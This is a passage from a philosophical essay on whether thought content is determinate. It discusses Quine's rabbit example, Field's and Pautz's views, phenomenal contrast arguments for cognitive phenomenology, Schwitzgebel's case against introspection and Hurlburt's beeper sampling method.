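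Local cases are also hard to describe without relying on definite concepts. Field explains what is wrong with "mass" using the terms "rest mass" and "relativistic mass", and the story of Fred uses separate names for the ants. If "Ant A" and "Ant B" had no definite reference either, it would be unclear what the trouble with "Charley" was. A follower of Quine can answer, much as Gregory replies to Searle, that the story requires only that "Ant A" and "Ant B" differ in reference, and that a proxy function preserves this difference. Local cases are therefore compatible with global indeterminacy, but they don't lead to it, because we understand them by taking the rest of our language at face value.

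The local cases also depend on the thinkers' ignorance of certain facts. The Newtonians did not know what happens at very high speeds, Fred did not know about the second ant, and Edwin had never heard of flying machines. Once people learn such a fact, they can see that their old usage left a question open and can settle it by introducing a new term. "Rabbit" is different because readers of Quine know what rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are, and they still find it clear that they think about rabbits.

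This difference is real, so the indeterminacy of "mass" does not by itself show that "rabbit" is indeterminate. But the readers' confidence is not much evidence that "rabbit" is determinate, because, as the reply to Searle showed, they would say that they mean rabbits and not rabbit stages whichever interpretation we adopted.

### A case that knowledge does not cure

In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field describes a mathematical example in which nobody is ignorant of anything relevant. He considers how to translate another community's terms for the two square roots of −1, i and −i. If we swap these roots everywhere, every correct calculation remains correct. For example, (2 + i)(1 + i) = 1 + 3i becomes (2 − i)(1 − i) = 1 − 3i. So nothing in the community's mathematics could favour translating one of its symbols as "i" rather than "−i". Field thinks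 it is a mistake to look for a hidden fact about which translation is right. He adds that if numbers exist, we can equally well present the example as a problem about what the community's terms refer to.

Learning more mathematics would not help, since mathematicians already know about the symmetry. They can still say, "By 'i' I mean i, and not −i," and this is true on both readings. Here, as Quine's followers claim about "rabbit", a person could feel quite sure of meaning one thing and know exactly what the alternative is, even though no fact settles which they mean.

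But their claim requires much more than this example does. Swapping i and −i leaves "plus" and "times" with their ordinary meanings, whereas a proxy function that reassigns "Flopsy" must also reassign predicates such as "is wooden". Someone can consistently accept that "i" is indeterminate, where a symmetry in the subject matter produces the indeterminacy, and still think that a relation such as causation rules out reinterpreting "Flopsy".

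### Tomatoes and electrons

Pautz raised a graded view against Graham, Horgan and Tienson. It falls between local and global indeterminacy, holding that perceptual beliefs are determinate but beliefs about electrons and arithmetic are not. Pautz does not adopt this view, but his own theory shows why it is attractive.

Pautz's theory modifies one by David Lewis, on which people have the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to them. The best interpretation makes their behaviour rational and their beliefs reasonable. Suppose that Karl reaches for a round object. One interpretation is that he wants something round and believes that it is in front of him. Another is that he wants a saucer of mud and believes that one is in front of him. Both make equal sense of his behaviour, but his experience is of something round, so only the first belief is reasonable and we can reject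 the second interpretation. Sensory experience rules out rival interpretations directly for beliefs about what a person can see, and much less directly for beliefs about electrons.

For experience to have this role, it must itself be determinate. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) imagines a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and a fast chemical process links the two colours. If, as the tracking theory says, having an experience were only a matter of a brain state's tracking something in the environment, nothing would settle whether a subject, Karl, has a black or a red experience when he looks at one of these objects. Pautz considers such indeterminacy incoherent for experience, whether or not it is possible for thought and language, and concludes that the tracking theory faces a problem. If experiences could be indeterminate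 in this way, the graded view would lose its reason for treating perceptual beliefs as special.

Pautz also argues that a person without a public language could have beliefs about colours, shapes and nearby objects, but could not believe that there are exactly 167 things behind him. If sophisticated beliefs depend on words, Quine's arguments about words apply to them more directly than to the belief that something red is present.

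How far determinacy extends beyond perception depends on what makes one interpretation better than another. Pautz thinks it can extend to arithmetic. He holds that, given the evidence people have, it is more reasonable to have beliefs about plus than about quus, so the best interpretation attributes beliefs about plus. He concedes that his theory is incomplete until someone explains what "best" means. Until then, a critic can accept the result about Karl's round object but refuse to extend it to arithmetic.

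Rabbits are a harder case for the graded view than tomatoes. Pautz describes a hunter, Elmer, who sees a rabbit and attends to the whole animal. This may rule out that Elmer believes he is seeing undetached rabbit parts. But a glance at a whole rabbit is also a glance at a whole rabbit stage, so it is less clear that his experience rules out stages.

The examples of Fred and Edwin suggest a further qualification, that a belief about something in full view can still be indeterminate if it involves a concept that the present experience does not fix. Ants and birds are as visible as tomatoes. While Fred watches Ant A, his belief that *this* is eating may well be determinate, but his belief that Charley is eating also draws on a name he has attached to two animals.

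People don't notice any boundary between the beliefs that experience fixes and the rest. The thought that seven and five make twelve seems just as definite as the thought that a tomato is red. If the graded view is right, only the thought about the tomato is as definite as it seems.

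## Arguments from the experience of understanding

On the graded view, beliefs about arithmetic are less determinate than beliefs about tomatoes because only sensory experience can fix what a belief is about. Terence Horgan and John Tienson disagree. They hold that thinking has its own phenomenal character, so what it is like to think that seven and five make twelve could fix the content of that thought without sensory experience. Many philosophers say they find no such character when they look for it. Its defenders usually answer with a *phenomenal contrast argument*.

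An argument of this kind starts from two experiences that are alike in every sensory respect and differ only in what the person understands. If they feel different, the defender concludes that understanding itself contributes to what the experience is like. A critic can deny that they feel different, but most critics say instead that the two experiences do differ in some sensory respect.

### Two listeners, boring relatives and a square of dots

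Galen Strawson describes two people who hear the same broadcast, but only one of them knows the language. Horgan and Tienson (2002) use his example and allow that the two may hear much the same thing at a raw sensory level. They think it obvious that the overall experiences differ, because only one listener has the experience of understanding what the sentences mean.

Nobody has both of these experiences, so Horgan and Tienson add cases that readers can try themselves. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" at first sounds like one word repeated five times. But "dog" is also a verb meaning to follow closely, and the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". It means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Once hearers realise this, they experience the same sounds differently.

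A hearer can understand "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a sentence about relatives who come to stay or about going to see relatives. Horgan and Tienson say that the sound can be the same in both cases while the total experience changes with the meaning.

Sudden insight in mathematics gives a third kind of case. Strawson's *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* illustrates the experience of thinking with several thoughts, one of which is that the gap between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1. Expanding (n + 1)² gives n² + 2n + 1, and subtracting n² leaves 2n + 1. Someone can check this algebra and still not see why the result is true. A diagram can show why. It starts with a square of dots with n dots on each side. To make the next larger square, we add a column of n dots on the right, a row of n dots along the bottom and one dot in the corner. A person might look at the diagram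 for a while before noticing this, and then see at once why the result holds for every n, although the diagram has not changed.

Pitt reports that Uriah Kriegel imagines someone who has no sensations or emotions but can still think, and asks what it is like for this person to reason mathematically. If it is like anything, the explanation can't be sensory. But a critic can answer that such a person would solve mathematical problems without being conscious of anything.

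### What else might differ

Critics agree that understanding has a causal effect on people's experience but deny that it is constitutive, or part, of that experience. Nes draws this distinction in *Thematic Unity in the Phenomenology of Thinking* and counts Michael Tye, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet as opponents of the constitutive account. On a causal account, grasping a sentence changes what we hear, picture or feel, and these changes make up the whole felt difference.

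In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Jesse Prinz describes a puzzle picture that looks like a jumble until the viewer recognises a person called Tim. Prinz says the viewer then mentally rotates the picture, treats a black bar as background, feels some pleasure at seeing a person and hears the name "Tim" inwardly. Each of these is a sensory or bodily change, so Prinz sees no need for a further experience of knowing what the picture shows.

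The regrouping that Prinz describes also explains the dogs sentence and the dot pattern well. Someone who understands the sentence hears its first three words as a unit and perhaps stresses the fourth a little. Someone who sees why the gap is 2n + 1 sees the added dots as two lines and a corner. Shifts of attention can also account for much of the broadcast example, since a person who knows the language hears separate words where others hear a continuous stream. Regrouping explains the sentence about boring relatives less well, because the hearer picks out the same words both times.

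A critic can use imagery or expectation to explain why the two readings of that sentence feel different. One reading may bring to mind guests on the sofa and the other a long drive, and each leads the hearer to expect a different next remark. Strawson tries to block such explanations by choosing dull sentences such as "This sentence has five words", which call up no particular picture or emotion. He contrasts hearing "I'm reading *War and Peace*" with hearing "tatooli mangbalang". But these two utterances also sound different, so the example lacks the control that made the contrast method persuasive.

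Strawson also has an argument that does not depend on matching sounds. People keep reading a book because they find what it says interesting. He thinks their interest must be a response to the character of their experience, and that it is plainly not a response to the look of the print. He is right about the print, but a critic can deny that the interest must be a response to the character of experience. Readers may instead be interested in what the book says, which they can grasp whether or not grasping it has a feel of its own.

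According to *Is There A Specific Experience of Thinking?* (2010), Tye and Briggs Wright attribute the contrasts to perceptual and emotional experience. Emotion fits the example of the proof, where the insight comes with a feeling of "Aha!", and the broadcast, where one listener may feel lost. But it is too coarse to explain everything people report. Two students who suddenly understand two different proofs may feel the same relief, yet each seems aware of having grasped something in particular. Emotion also fits the sentence about boring relatives poorly, since neither reading need be more puzzling or more pleasant than the other.

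Tye has also argued that the feel of a thought comes from the sound of the words that run through one's head. *The Feel of Thoughts* (2006) describes his argument that on a planet like Burge's, where another liquid takes the place of water, people's thoughts about that liquid presumably feel just like our thoughts about water, although the contents differ. This shows that *some* differences in content don't affect how a thought feels, but others still might.

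Inner speech cannot explain the difference in experience between the two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring," because the words are the same. Horgan and Tienson also describe someone in a workshop who reaches for an out-of-sight tool while absorbed in a philosophical conversation. The person thinks that the tool is in the cabinet, but the only words they are using are about philosophy. Here a critic can still appeal to a fleeting image of the cabinet or a readiness to reach for it.

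Elisabetta Sacchi reversed the method by holding the understanding constant and changing the sounds. In Pitt's retelling, a bilingual speaker hears "A cat is on the mat" and then "Un gatto è sul tappeto", and notices that the two experiences have something in common, which can't be the sound. Pitt finds this convincing but concedes that a determined critic could say that the speaker only has a general feeling of understanding both times, or merely doesn't feel bewildered. A shared image of a cat would also explain the similarity.

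The causal account has its own difficulty when critics use it to explain what makes a thought conscious. *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* points out that an unconscious thought that grass is green could cause an image and still remain unconscious. Causing an experience is therefore not enough to make a thought conscious.

Carruthers and Veillet also argue directly against an experience of thinking. A person could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what red looks like. They think that anything with phenomenal character leaves this kind of explanatory gap, and that concepts leave none. Pitt replies by imagining Mary, who lives in a room where a device blocks all thought but leaves her senses intact. When somebody switches it off, he says, she learns what it is like to think. Pitt admits that opponents will deny that her experience changes, and claims only that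 the story makes sense. This claim is enough to answer Carruthers and Veillet, who hold that such a gap is inconceivable, but it won't persuade anyone the contrast cases didn't convince.

No single sensory explanation covers all the cases, so critics have to use different explanations for different cases. This is legitimate, since the felt differences need not have a common source. Pitt believes in cognitive phenomenology, but he concludes that contrast arguments are too vulnerable to prove it and tend to end with people reporting different things about their own minds. The ambiguous sentence about boring relatives seems to me the hardest case for the critics. It makes it reasonable to suppose that cognitive phenomenology exists, though not to be sure of it.

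### From a feel to a content

Even if it exists, it may do little for determinacy. Pitt, in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, a paper from 2004, distinguishes three claims, which he labels "proprietary", "distinctive" and "individuative":

1. Thinking has a phenomenal character different from that of sensations, images and emotions.
2. This character differs from one thought to another.
3. The character of a thought constitutes its content.

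Quine's opponents need the third claim in a strong form: there is a *unique* content that anyone with a given cognitive character must be thinking. Pautz states this for at least some thoughts. The broadcast case supports only the first claim, because a general feeling of understanding, the same for every sentence, would be enough to distinguish the two listeners' experiences. The boring relatives case supports the second. No contrast case supports the third, because each shows only that two experiences differ.

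Pitt has a separate argument for all three. People can normally tell which thought they are having without inferring it. He thinks they could not do this unless every type of thought had its own character and that character constituted the thought's content. Pautz objects that direct knowledge need not be knowledge of a feel. Bertrand Russell, for example, thought people could be directly acquainted with the fact that two and two are four. Burge's self-verifying judgments raise another problem. Because these judgments are correct on every interpretation, people could identify their thoughts even if those thoughts had no unique contents.

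Horgan and Tienson apply the third claim to Quine. They compare the thought that rabbits have tails with the thought that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". The 
idea that it is indeterminate which of these one is thinking seems to them "plainly false", and false "for phenomenological reasons", because what it is like to think the first thought differs from what it would be like to think the second.

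They expect critics to say that only the inner words differ. They answer with the example of the tool, and add that when people do think in words, the words are experienced as meaning something and not merely as sounds. Suppose they are right that the two thoughts differ in cognitive phenomenology and not just in imagery.

The conclusion about indeterminacy still does not follow, because we cannot tell from a felt difference between two thoughts which content belongs to which thought. Similarly, we can see that a red cloakroom ticket differs from a blue one, and may even know that they belong to different coats, but we cannot tell from the colours which coat belongs to which ticket. As in the reply to Searle, an interpretation based on a proxy function also assigns the two thoughts different contents, so we would expect the felt difference on both the usual interpretation and its rival.

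Horgan and Tienson can say that they compare the two thoughts only to draw attention to the felt character of the first, which determines its content on its own. But then the felt difference is no longer their evidence, and they need some other reason to think that a thought with this character must be about rabbits and nothing else.

A thought's phenomenal character could also fix an indeterminate content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, remark that if thoughts about rabbits and thoughts about rabbit parts felt the same, that feel could fix a shared, indeterminate content. They add that thoughts that feel different should differ in content. But two different contents can both be indeterminate, as with the Newtonians' "mass" and Fred's "Charley".

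Bailey and Richards's main objection concerns structure. A sentence's truth conditions depend on what its words mean and how they are ordered. Bailey and Richards compare "Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets" with "There are subsets and there are rabbit tails and there are undetached rabbit parts". The two thoughts are true in different circumstances, but the same images and feelings might accompany both. If the character of a thought has no parts, like a mood, a finite mind would need a separate character for each of the endless thoughts it could have. If the character is built from parts, as a sentence is, Bailey and Richards suspect that it gets its structure from the content it was supposed to explain.

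If the experienced character of a concept changed with its surroundings, as a grey square looks different on a darker background, thoughts could not be built from stable parts. Pitt says in his book that introspection reveals no such change. In his example, the concept of a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, has the same character in the thought that chiliagons are plane figures as in the thought that Descartes liked them. This would explain how the characters of concepts could combine, but anyone who finds no such characters by introspection can't check whether they stay the same.

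### What happens if the feels change places

Pautz tests the third claim by imagining that the two characters swap places in his hunter, Elmer, whose sensory experience and behaviour stay the same. Elmer still looks at the whole animal, says "There's a rabbit" and insists that he doesn't mean just a part of it. If the character alone fixes the content, he is now thinking about an undetached rabbit part, which Pautz finds absurd. Pautz also imagines a baby who can't count but briefly has the character that supposedly goes with thinking that two plus two equals four, and he denies that the baby would be thinking it.

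A defender could say that such cases are impossible because a character of this kind always comes with the right abilities. Pautz suggests this reply himself, but objects that the connection would be one more brute fact.

Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, allows that we can conceive of swapped characters but draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone says "It's raining" and reaches for an umbrella, but has the experience that goes with thinking that it is *not* raining. Lennon considers this person irrational, like somebody who feels pain and says "I like this!" On a theory that ties content to behaviour, there would be nothing wrong with either of them.

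The comparison works better for pain than for thought, because pain hurts whatever the sufferer does about it. The person with the umbrella is irrational only if the experience already amounts to a thought that it isn't raining, which Pautz disputes. Elmer is an even less promising case for Lennon, because a rabbit is in view whenever an undetached rabbit part is. Aiming at the animal makes sense whichever of the two he is thinking about, and no conflict would appear until he did something like counting rabbits.

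### "It just can"

Pautz quotes Strawson's answer to the question of how experience can make content determinate: "It just can". This is close to refusing to answer. White calls earlier claims that phenomenal character removes indeterminacy "largely programmatic".

Strawson does not claim that experience alone determines what a thought is about. He imagines two people who have exactly the same experience, as of thinking about a certain statue on Easter Island. One has seen the statue or pictures of it, while a freak disturbance in the brain caused the other's experience. Strawson says that only the first is thinking about the statue, entirely because of the difference in causes. Horgan and Tienson likewise hold that phenomenal character fixes only the content that a thinker would share with a duplicate in quite different surroundings. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) criticizes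 them for not making it clear enough what kind of content this is.

This suggests that a person's surroundings would settle that a thought is about rabbits and not about some similar animal on another planet. The experience of understanding would have to settle that it is about whole rabbits and not their stages or parts, since all of these are among the thought's causes.

Pitt gives a better account of how experience could do this. In 2004 he deferred the question of how phenomenal character determines content. In *The Quality of Thought* he answers that the character is the content. Any experience with a certain thundery character is an experience of the sound of thunder, whatever caused it, and we don't need a further fact to connect the two. Likewise, thinking that rabbits have tails is having an experience of a certain kind. On this view, the comparison with cloakroom tickets fails because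 the content is not a separate item, like a coat, that has to be matched to the character.

But Pitt's use of "content" is narrower than the one at issue between Quine and his critics. Tim Bayne and Tom McClelland, in *Finding the Feel* (2016), observe that seeing a red square is very different from thinking about one. If content and character are identical, it is hard to see how the two could have the same content. Pitt replies that a visual experience of blue and the concept of blue have different contents because they present the same colour differently. On this account, the content of a thought is distinct from what it refers to. A proxy function can change what experiences refer to while leaving the experiences themselves unchanged, so Quine could accept that content and character are identical and still ask his question about reference.

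Pitt could say that the experience of thinking about rabbits presents whole, lasting animals, so the thought could not refer to anything else. That would exclude Quine's alternatives, but it is a further claim. Neither the identity of content with phenomenal character nor the felt difference between two thoughts establishes it.

Defenders also give conflicting accounts of how easy cognitive phenomenology is to find. Horgan and Tienson write that "you cannot miss" it if you pay attention. Robert Wilson tried, and reported that he first thought that George Bush was President with sounds and pictures from CNN, and later had the same thought with nothing in particular. Lennon replies that failing to notice something is different from noticing that it is absent, and that Wilson was attending to the imagery and overlooked what the two thoughts had in common. Pitt calls the experience of thinking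 "a thing for connoisseurs" and adds that it is faint and brief, that inner speech drowns it out, and that we have to use thought to look for it.

These are good explanations of why Wilson might have missed the experience, but they make it harder to call indeterminacy *plainly* false for phenomenological reasons. Wilson had no doubt that both his thoughts were about Bush. Lennon argues that Wilson could not have known this unless there was something it was like to think them. If so, Wilson was relying on an experience he could not find when he looked, and he was confident about what he was thinking without knowing where that confidence came from.

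## Schwitzgebel's case that people misjudge their current experience

Horgan and Tienson write that nobody who pays attention can miss the experience of thinking, but Robert Wilson paid attention and did not find it. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that such disagreements are common and are evidence that introspection is unreliable. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that most people make large and lasting mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm, attentive and sincere.

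Schwitzgebel argues, with examples, that people misjudge even broad features of their ordinary experience. Philosophers had long accepted that people can be wrong about their motives, their character or the reasons for their choices, but most made an exception for present experience. Even those who denied that introspection is infallible usually thought its errors were limited to brief slips, fine details, or people who were ill or under stress.

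Schwitzgebel allows that some judgments about current experience are safe. Someone who looks at a bright red object in good light and judges that they are experiencing red is almost certainly right, as is someone in severe pain who judges that they are in pain. But in good light people are just as unlikely to be wrong about the object, so these cases don't show that we know our experience better than the world around us.

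### A playing card at arm's length

Most people tell Schwitzgebel that they see a fairly wide area clearly at once, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. He tests this with a demonstration from Dennett. Someone draws a playing card without looking at it and holds it at arm's length, just outside their field of view. They keep their eyes fixed on a point ahead and slowly move the card towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell its colour, suit and value. Even when it is almost there, they may be unable to tell a jack from a queen. Human eyes detect precise shapes and colours only in a central region one or two degrees wide, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

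The card shows what people can detect, which may differ from what they experience. Schwitzgebel grants that memory and background knowledge could fill in the rest of the scene, so that the whole desk looks sharp. For evidence about experience, he asks people to let their eyes roam over a book cover while they consider how it looks in the places where they are *not* looking. Most eventually decide that the clear region is tiny and moves rapidly over an indistinct background, and say they were wrong before.

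Schwitzgebel suspects that people make this mistake because they check whether each object looks clear by moving their eyes to it. The stapler looks clear when they look at it, and so does the pen, so they conclude that everything was clear at once. A child might similarly conclude that the light in a refrigerator is always on, because it is on whenever the child opens the door.

Perhaps these people were right at first, and Schwitzgebel persuaded them to change a correct answer. He replies that they would then be wrong now, after careful reflection in good conditions, so they have misjudged their experience either way. This reply assumes that they meant the same thing by "clear" both times. Someone might first say that the whole desk looks clear, meaning that nothing on it looks blurred, and later deny it, meaning that not every part looks detailed. Both statements could be true, and this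 is hard to rule out because Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from informal conversations. But most of the people he talked to said that they had been mistaken about their experience, which is some reason to believe that they were.

### What joy feels like

Schwitzgebel's case about emotion relies on questions. Does joy always feel the same, or is it sometimes a thrill in the body and sometimes something in the head? Is the experience of anger just a set of bodily sensations? Does it have a location, and do angry people ever literally see red? Schwitzgebel expects most people to hesitate over these questions, although they have felt joy and anger all their lives, whereas anybody can say at once how many wheels a car has. He thinks the difficulty goes beyond finding words. The owner of an orange car may know its exact shade and be unable to name it, but with emotions the experience itself seems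 unclear.

Some of these questions ask too much of introspection. A reviewer of Schwitzgebel's later book *Perplexities of Consciousness* objects that introspection can only describe the emotion a person is having now, and that people need memory and inference to judge whether joy *always* feels the same. This is a fair criticism of the general questions, but Schwitzgebel also asks about single moments. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger, finds none and denies it. He says she is usually right in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

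One could answer that his anger was unconscious, so he wasn't wrong about his experience. Schwitzgebel finds it implausible that this is always the case, but he can't prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have no accepted measure of conscious experience that could overrule what people say about it. Even with pain, when someone's report conflicts with the physiological signs, it is unclear which to believe. Disagreement between people can show that someone is wrong without such a measure. If two people have the same kind of experience but describe it in contradictory ways, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which.

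### Seventeen to eight

In the summer of 2002, David Chalmers and David Hoy ran a seminar in Santa Cruz for professional philosophers of mind. The participants spent a week on the relation between experience and aboutness, and especially on whether thought has a distinctive phenomenal character. In a poll at the end of the week, seventeen said that thought has such a character and eight said that it doesn't. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, only he and one other participant said that they didn't know.

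His argument from this disagreement has four steps:

1. The participants examined their own thinking carefully, at length and in good conditions.
2. They came to opposite conclusions about whether it includes a distinctive experience.
3. People's experience does not differ as much as these conclusions do.
4. So many of the participants were badly wrong about a basic feature of their own experience.

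About a third of those who gave an answer were wrong if the majority was right, and about two thirds if the minority was. Either mistake would be large, since these people had been occupied with thoughts all week. The eight would have overlooked something that was constantly present, or the seventeen would have invented a whole category of experience.

Schwitzgebel defends the third step by comparing minds with bodies. Some feet are bony and others are fat, but all have skin and long bones running to the toes. He thinks it would be strange if two people with similar brains and behaviour differed in their experience as much as members of different species. He would accept such differences if people's abilities varied to match. The argument is good for vision, because a person whose vision was sharp across 100 degrees should read the playing card much sooner than everyone else. It is weaker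 for thought, because nobody has said what a person with a distinctive experience of thinking should be able to do better than a person without one. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who has debated these questions with Schwitzgebel at length, believes that inner experience does vary widely.

Another possibility is that people's experiences are alike until they introspect. Looking for an experience of thinking might produce one in some people and dissolve it in others, so everybody at Santa Cruz could have reported correctly. Schwitzgebel objects that introspection would then tell us little about ordinary, unexamined experience. People who changed their minds would also have to be right both times without noticing that their experience had changed. The proposal would not help Quine's opponents either, because if the experience that is supposed to make thoughts determinate appeared only when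 people looked for it, it could not explain why their other thoughts are determinate.

### Questions that introspection may not answer

The participants may also have disagreed about something other than their experience. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a blog post on the role of introspection in this debate, draws on work by Tim Bayne and Maja Spener to list the possible explanations for such disagreements. People might differ in their experiences, in how they use terms such as "phenomenal", or in the theories they bring to the question. Or introspection might be unable to settle the question.

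Schwitzgebel accepts that part of the disagreement is about words. Some of the eight denied any experience of thinking, while others said that it consists entirely of imagery, and he suspects that they differed only over whether having an image counts as thinking. He doesn't believe that the main dispute is only about words. When he thinks of the Prince of Wales and sets aside any pictures or inner words, he finds it hard to tell whether anything is left. A difference in vocabulary between two philosophers would not explain why one philosopher is unsure. But he might be unsure because he doesn't know what would count as something left over, which is again partly a question about words.

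The post's own explanation is that introspection cannot settle the question. Two people who disagree about what is in a closed box may both have perfect eyesight, because neither can see inside. People can know by introspection that they are thinking about dinner, and that the thought feels different from their hunger. But the philosophers' question is whether some thoughts involve an experience that no sensory state could provide, and people don't normally learn such general facts about what is possible by introspection. Both sides agree about simpler matters, such as whether they can tell at once that they are consciously thinking that 3 is prime. On this account, the participants introspected well enough but claimed more than they had learned by it.

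Schwitzgebel replies that nobody blames a stock-price program for not reporting the weather, but that reporting basic features of experience is exactly what introspection is for. He also sees no difference between how people judge that they are seeing red and how they judge the width of their clear vision. The post's explanation still seems to explain the poll better, because it also accounts for why the two sides agree about so much else. But it suggests that people are bad at noticing the limits of introspection, since twenty-five participants gave a definite answer to a question that, on this explanation, introspection did not settle.

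Other evidence counts against general pessimism about introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1978 experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, who showed people pairs of letters and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order. Participants then described how they had reached their answers. Some reported running through a series of letters, such as L, M, N, O for the pair MO, and the longer the series, the longer they had taken to answer. When participants said they had simply known, they had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were. The reports matched the independently measured response times, so people could apparently tell what had just gone through their minds. But the encyclopedia adds that people are not especially good at noticing when their minds have wandered.

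*What Kinds of Disagreement Are Introspective Disputes?* suggests that the word "introspection" probably covers many different processes. If so, a mistake about peripheral vision gives little reason to distrust a report about a thought. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne also thinks that Schwitzgebel's argument falls short of its aims and that some kinds of experience are more elusive than others.

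The philosopher Uriah Kriegel compares introspection to the human sense of smell, which is weak but better than nothing. He claims only that, for most kinds of experience and in normal circumstances, people who report an experience are more likely to be having it than people who don't. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, almost agrees, but points out that this guarantees little, since it would be true even if people who reported an experience had it 4 per cent of the time and everyone else had it 2 per cent.

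### Ice on the neck

Some philosophers accept that people often misjudge their experience but deny that the experience itself misleads them. In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Smithies describes an initiation in which someone threatens a newcomer with a red-hot poker and then touches the newcomer's neck with an ice cube. The newcomer believes that the sensation is burning heat. Smithies holds that the cold sensation gave the newcomer a good reason to believe that it was cold, and that the newcomer failed to use that reason. A perceptual illusion gives people a reason to believe something false. Introspection can't do this, in his view, because what justifies a belief about an experience is the experience itself.

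On Smithies's view, if Horgan's thoughts have a distinctive phenomenal character, Horgan has a reason to believe that they do, whatever his colleagues say. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine two equally careful and able groups that disagree about this, one of which happens to be right. It seems odd to say that only its members have good reason for their view, when they would have been just as confident if they had been wrong. Smithies answers that an ideal introspector would get it right, and that ordinary people who cannot tell might do best to suspend judgment. Schwitzgebel thinks this answer concedes the important point. An ideal mathematician could have been sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it, but a person who believed it out of admiration for Fermat had no good reason to.

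Schwitzgebel concedes that a demon who controlled a perfectly rational person's senses could deceive them about the world, and could not use quite the same method to deceive them about their experience. But Quine's critics are ordinary introspectors. To use their experience as evidence, they need to be able to tell what it is like, and Smithies's theory does not imply that they can.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, attribute the mistakes to how people classify their experiences. Someone who sips from a can of Orangina that secretly contains chocolate milk may be too surprised to say what the taste is, but is certainly aware of it. A dental patient with a numbed tooth may take a sensation for dull pain and then realise that it is only pressure, though the sensation hasn't changed. Giustina and Kriegel challenge critics to find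 a case where the awareness itself was at fault and not the classification. They also argue that such awareness may be infallible, but this argument rests on a theory of consciousness that they assume and don't defend in the paper.

Even if awareness were infallible, Searle and Horgan would still lack the premise they need. To say "My thought is about rabbits and not about rabbit stages" is to classify the thought, and Giustina and Kriegel agree that people can get such classifications wrong. Awareness without classification cannot support one description of a thought over another until the thinker makes a judgment about the thought.

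### Thinking of a pink elephant

Schwitzgebel's examples are all about experience, whereas determinacy concerns the content of thought. He allows that the judgment "I'm thinking of a pink elephant" may be true whenever somebody makes it, much as Burge held. But he doesn't attribute this to introspection, because anyone who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore is also bound to be right, without looking inward. He also doubts that the judgment about the elephant concerns experience. He could accept that he was thinking of a pink elephant and still doubt that he had pictured one, said the words to himself or had a wordless experience of thinking of one.

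The seventeen and the eight in the poll disagreed about what thinking is like, but they could all have known what their thoughts were about. The poll therefore does not show that anyone was wrong about what they were thinking, so Schwitzgebel's argument gives Quine no direct support.

Schwitzgebel's case does weaken the attempt to argue for determinacy from phenomenal character, because a third of the professionals who gave an answer at Santa Cruz denied that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. A defender could reply that we are surer of determinacy than of cognitive phenomenology, and can infer cognitive phenomenology from determinacy, as Graham, Horgan and Tienson do. But then cognitive phenomenology could not also be our evidence for determinacy.

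Horgan concedes that introspection alone cannot answer some questions about the content of experience. For example, people who raise an arm experience the movement as up to them, but Horgan thinks they cannot tell just by attending to this experience whether it presents the movement as undetermined by earlier events. Whether a thought about a rabbit excludes rabbit stages seems to be a similar question, since it is also about what an experience represents and what it leaves open. Horgan could say that the rabbit question is easier because people don't hesitate over it. But before they try the playing card test, people also don't hesitate to say that they see a large part of the desk clearly.

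The word "seems" can hide this difficulty. Schwitzgebel points out that "It seems to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat" expresses an opinion rather than describing an experience, whereas "The top line seems longer" can describe how an illusion looks to someone who knows the lines are equal. "It seems to me that my thought is definitely about rabbits" could be either kind of statement. If it expresses an opinion, the speaker still needs a reason for it. If it describes an experience, it is the kind of judgment that Schwitzgebel has given us grounds to doubt.

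Better science may eventually help detect some mistakes about experience. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that researchers can answer sceptics such as Schwitzgebel by looking for regularities in nature, finding the best explanation for them, and repeating the process as evidence accumulates. Researchers would then have reason to doubt reports that fit no such regularity. This method could help settle how much of a scene people see clearly, but it could not show whether someone was wrong to rule out a reinterpretation by proxy function, because every report, action and brain event would be the same on both interpretations.

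The same fact may help explain why people feel so sure. Schwitzgebel suspects that we become overconfident about our experience because nobody ever catches our mistakes about it. Someone will eventually correct a person who confuses rabbits with hares. But nobody could correct a person who wrongly believed that their thoughts were determinately about rabbits, since nothing the person said or did would reveal the mistake.

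## Sampling inner experience with a beeper

Most of Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from people who answered general questions about their experience or deliberately introspected. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt also distrusts such reports, but he thinks people can describe their experience accurately if an investigator asks about single moments and trains them to answer. Many subjects of his method, *descriptive experience sampling* (DES), report *unsymbolized thinking*, which is thinking something specific without words, images or other symbols. Their reports are a test of Dennett's suggestion that thoughts appear definite because we put them into words.

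### A beep, a note and an interview

Hurlburt and Akhter describe the procedure in *Unsymbolized thinking* (2008). The subject goes through an ordinary day wearing an earphone connected to a beeper. It beeps at random moments, and each time the subject tries to catch whatever was in their experience just before the sound and immediately makes a note of it. Within 24 hours, an investigator interviews the subject about that day's beeps, usually six of them. The two repeat this process over several more days.

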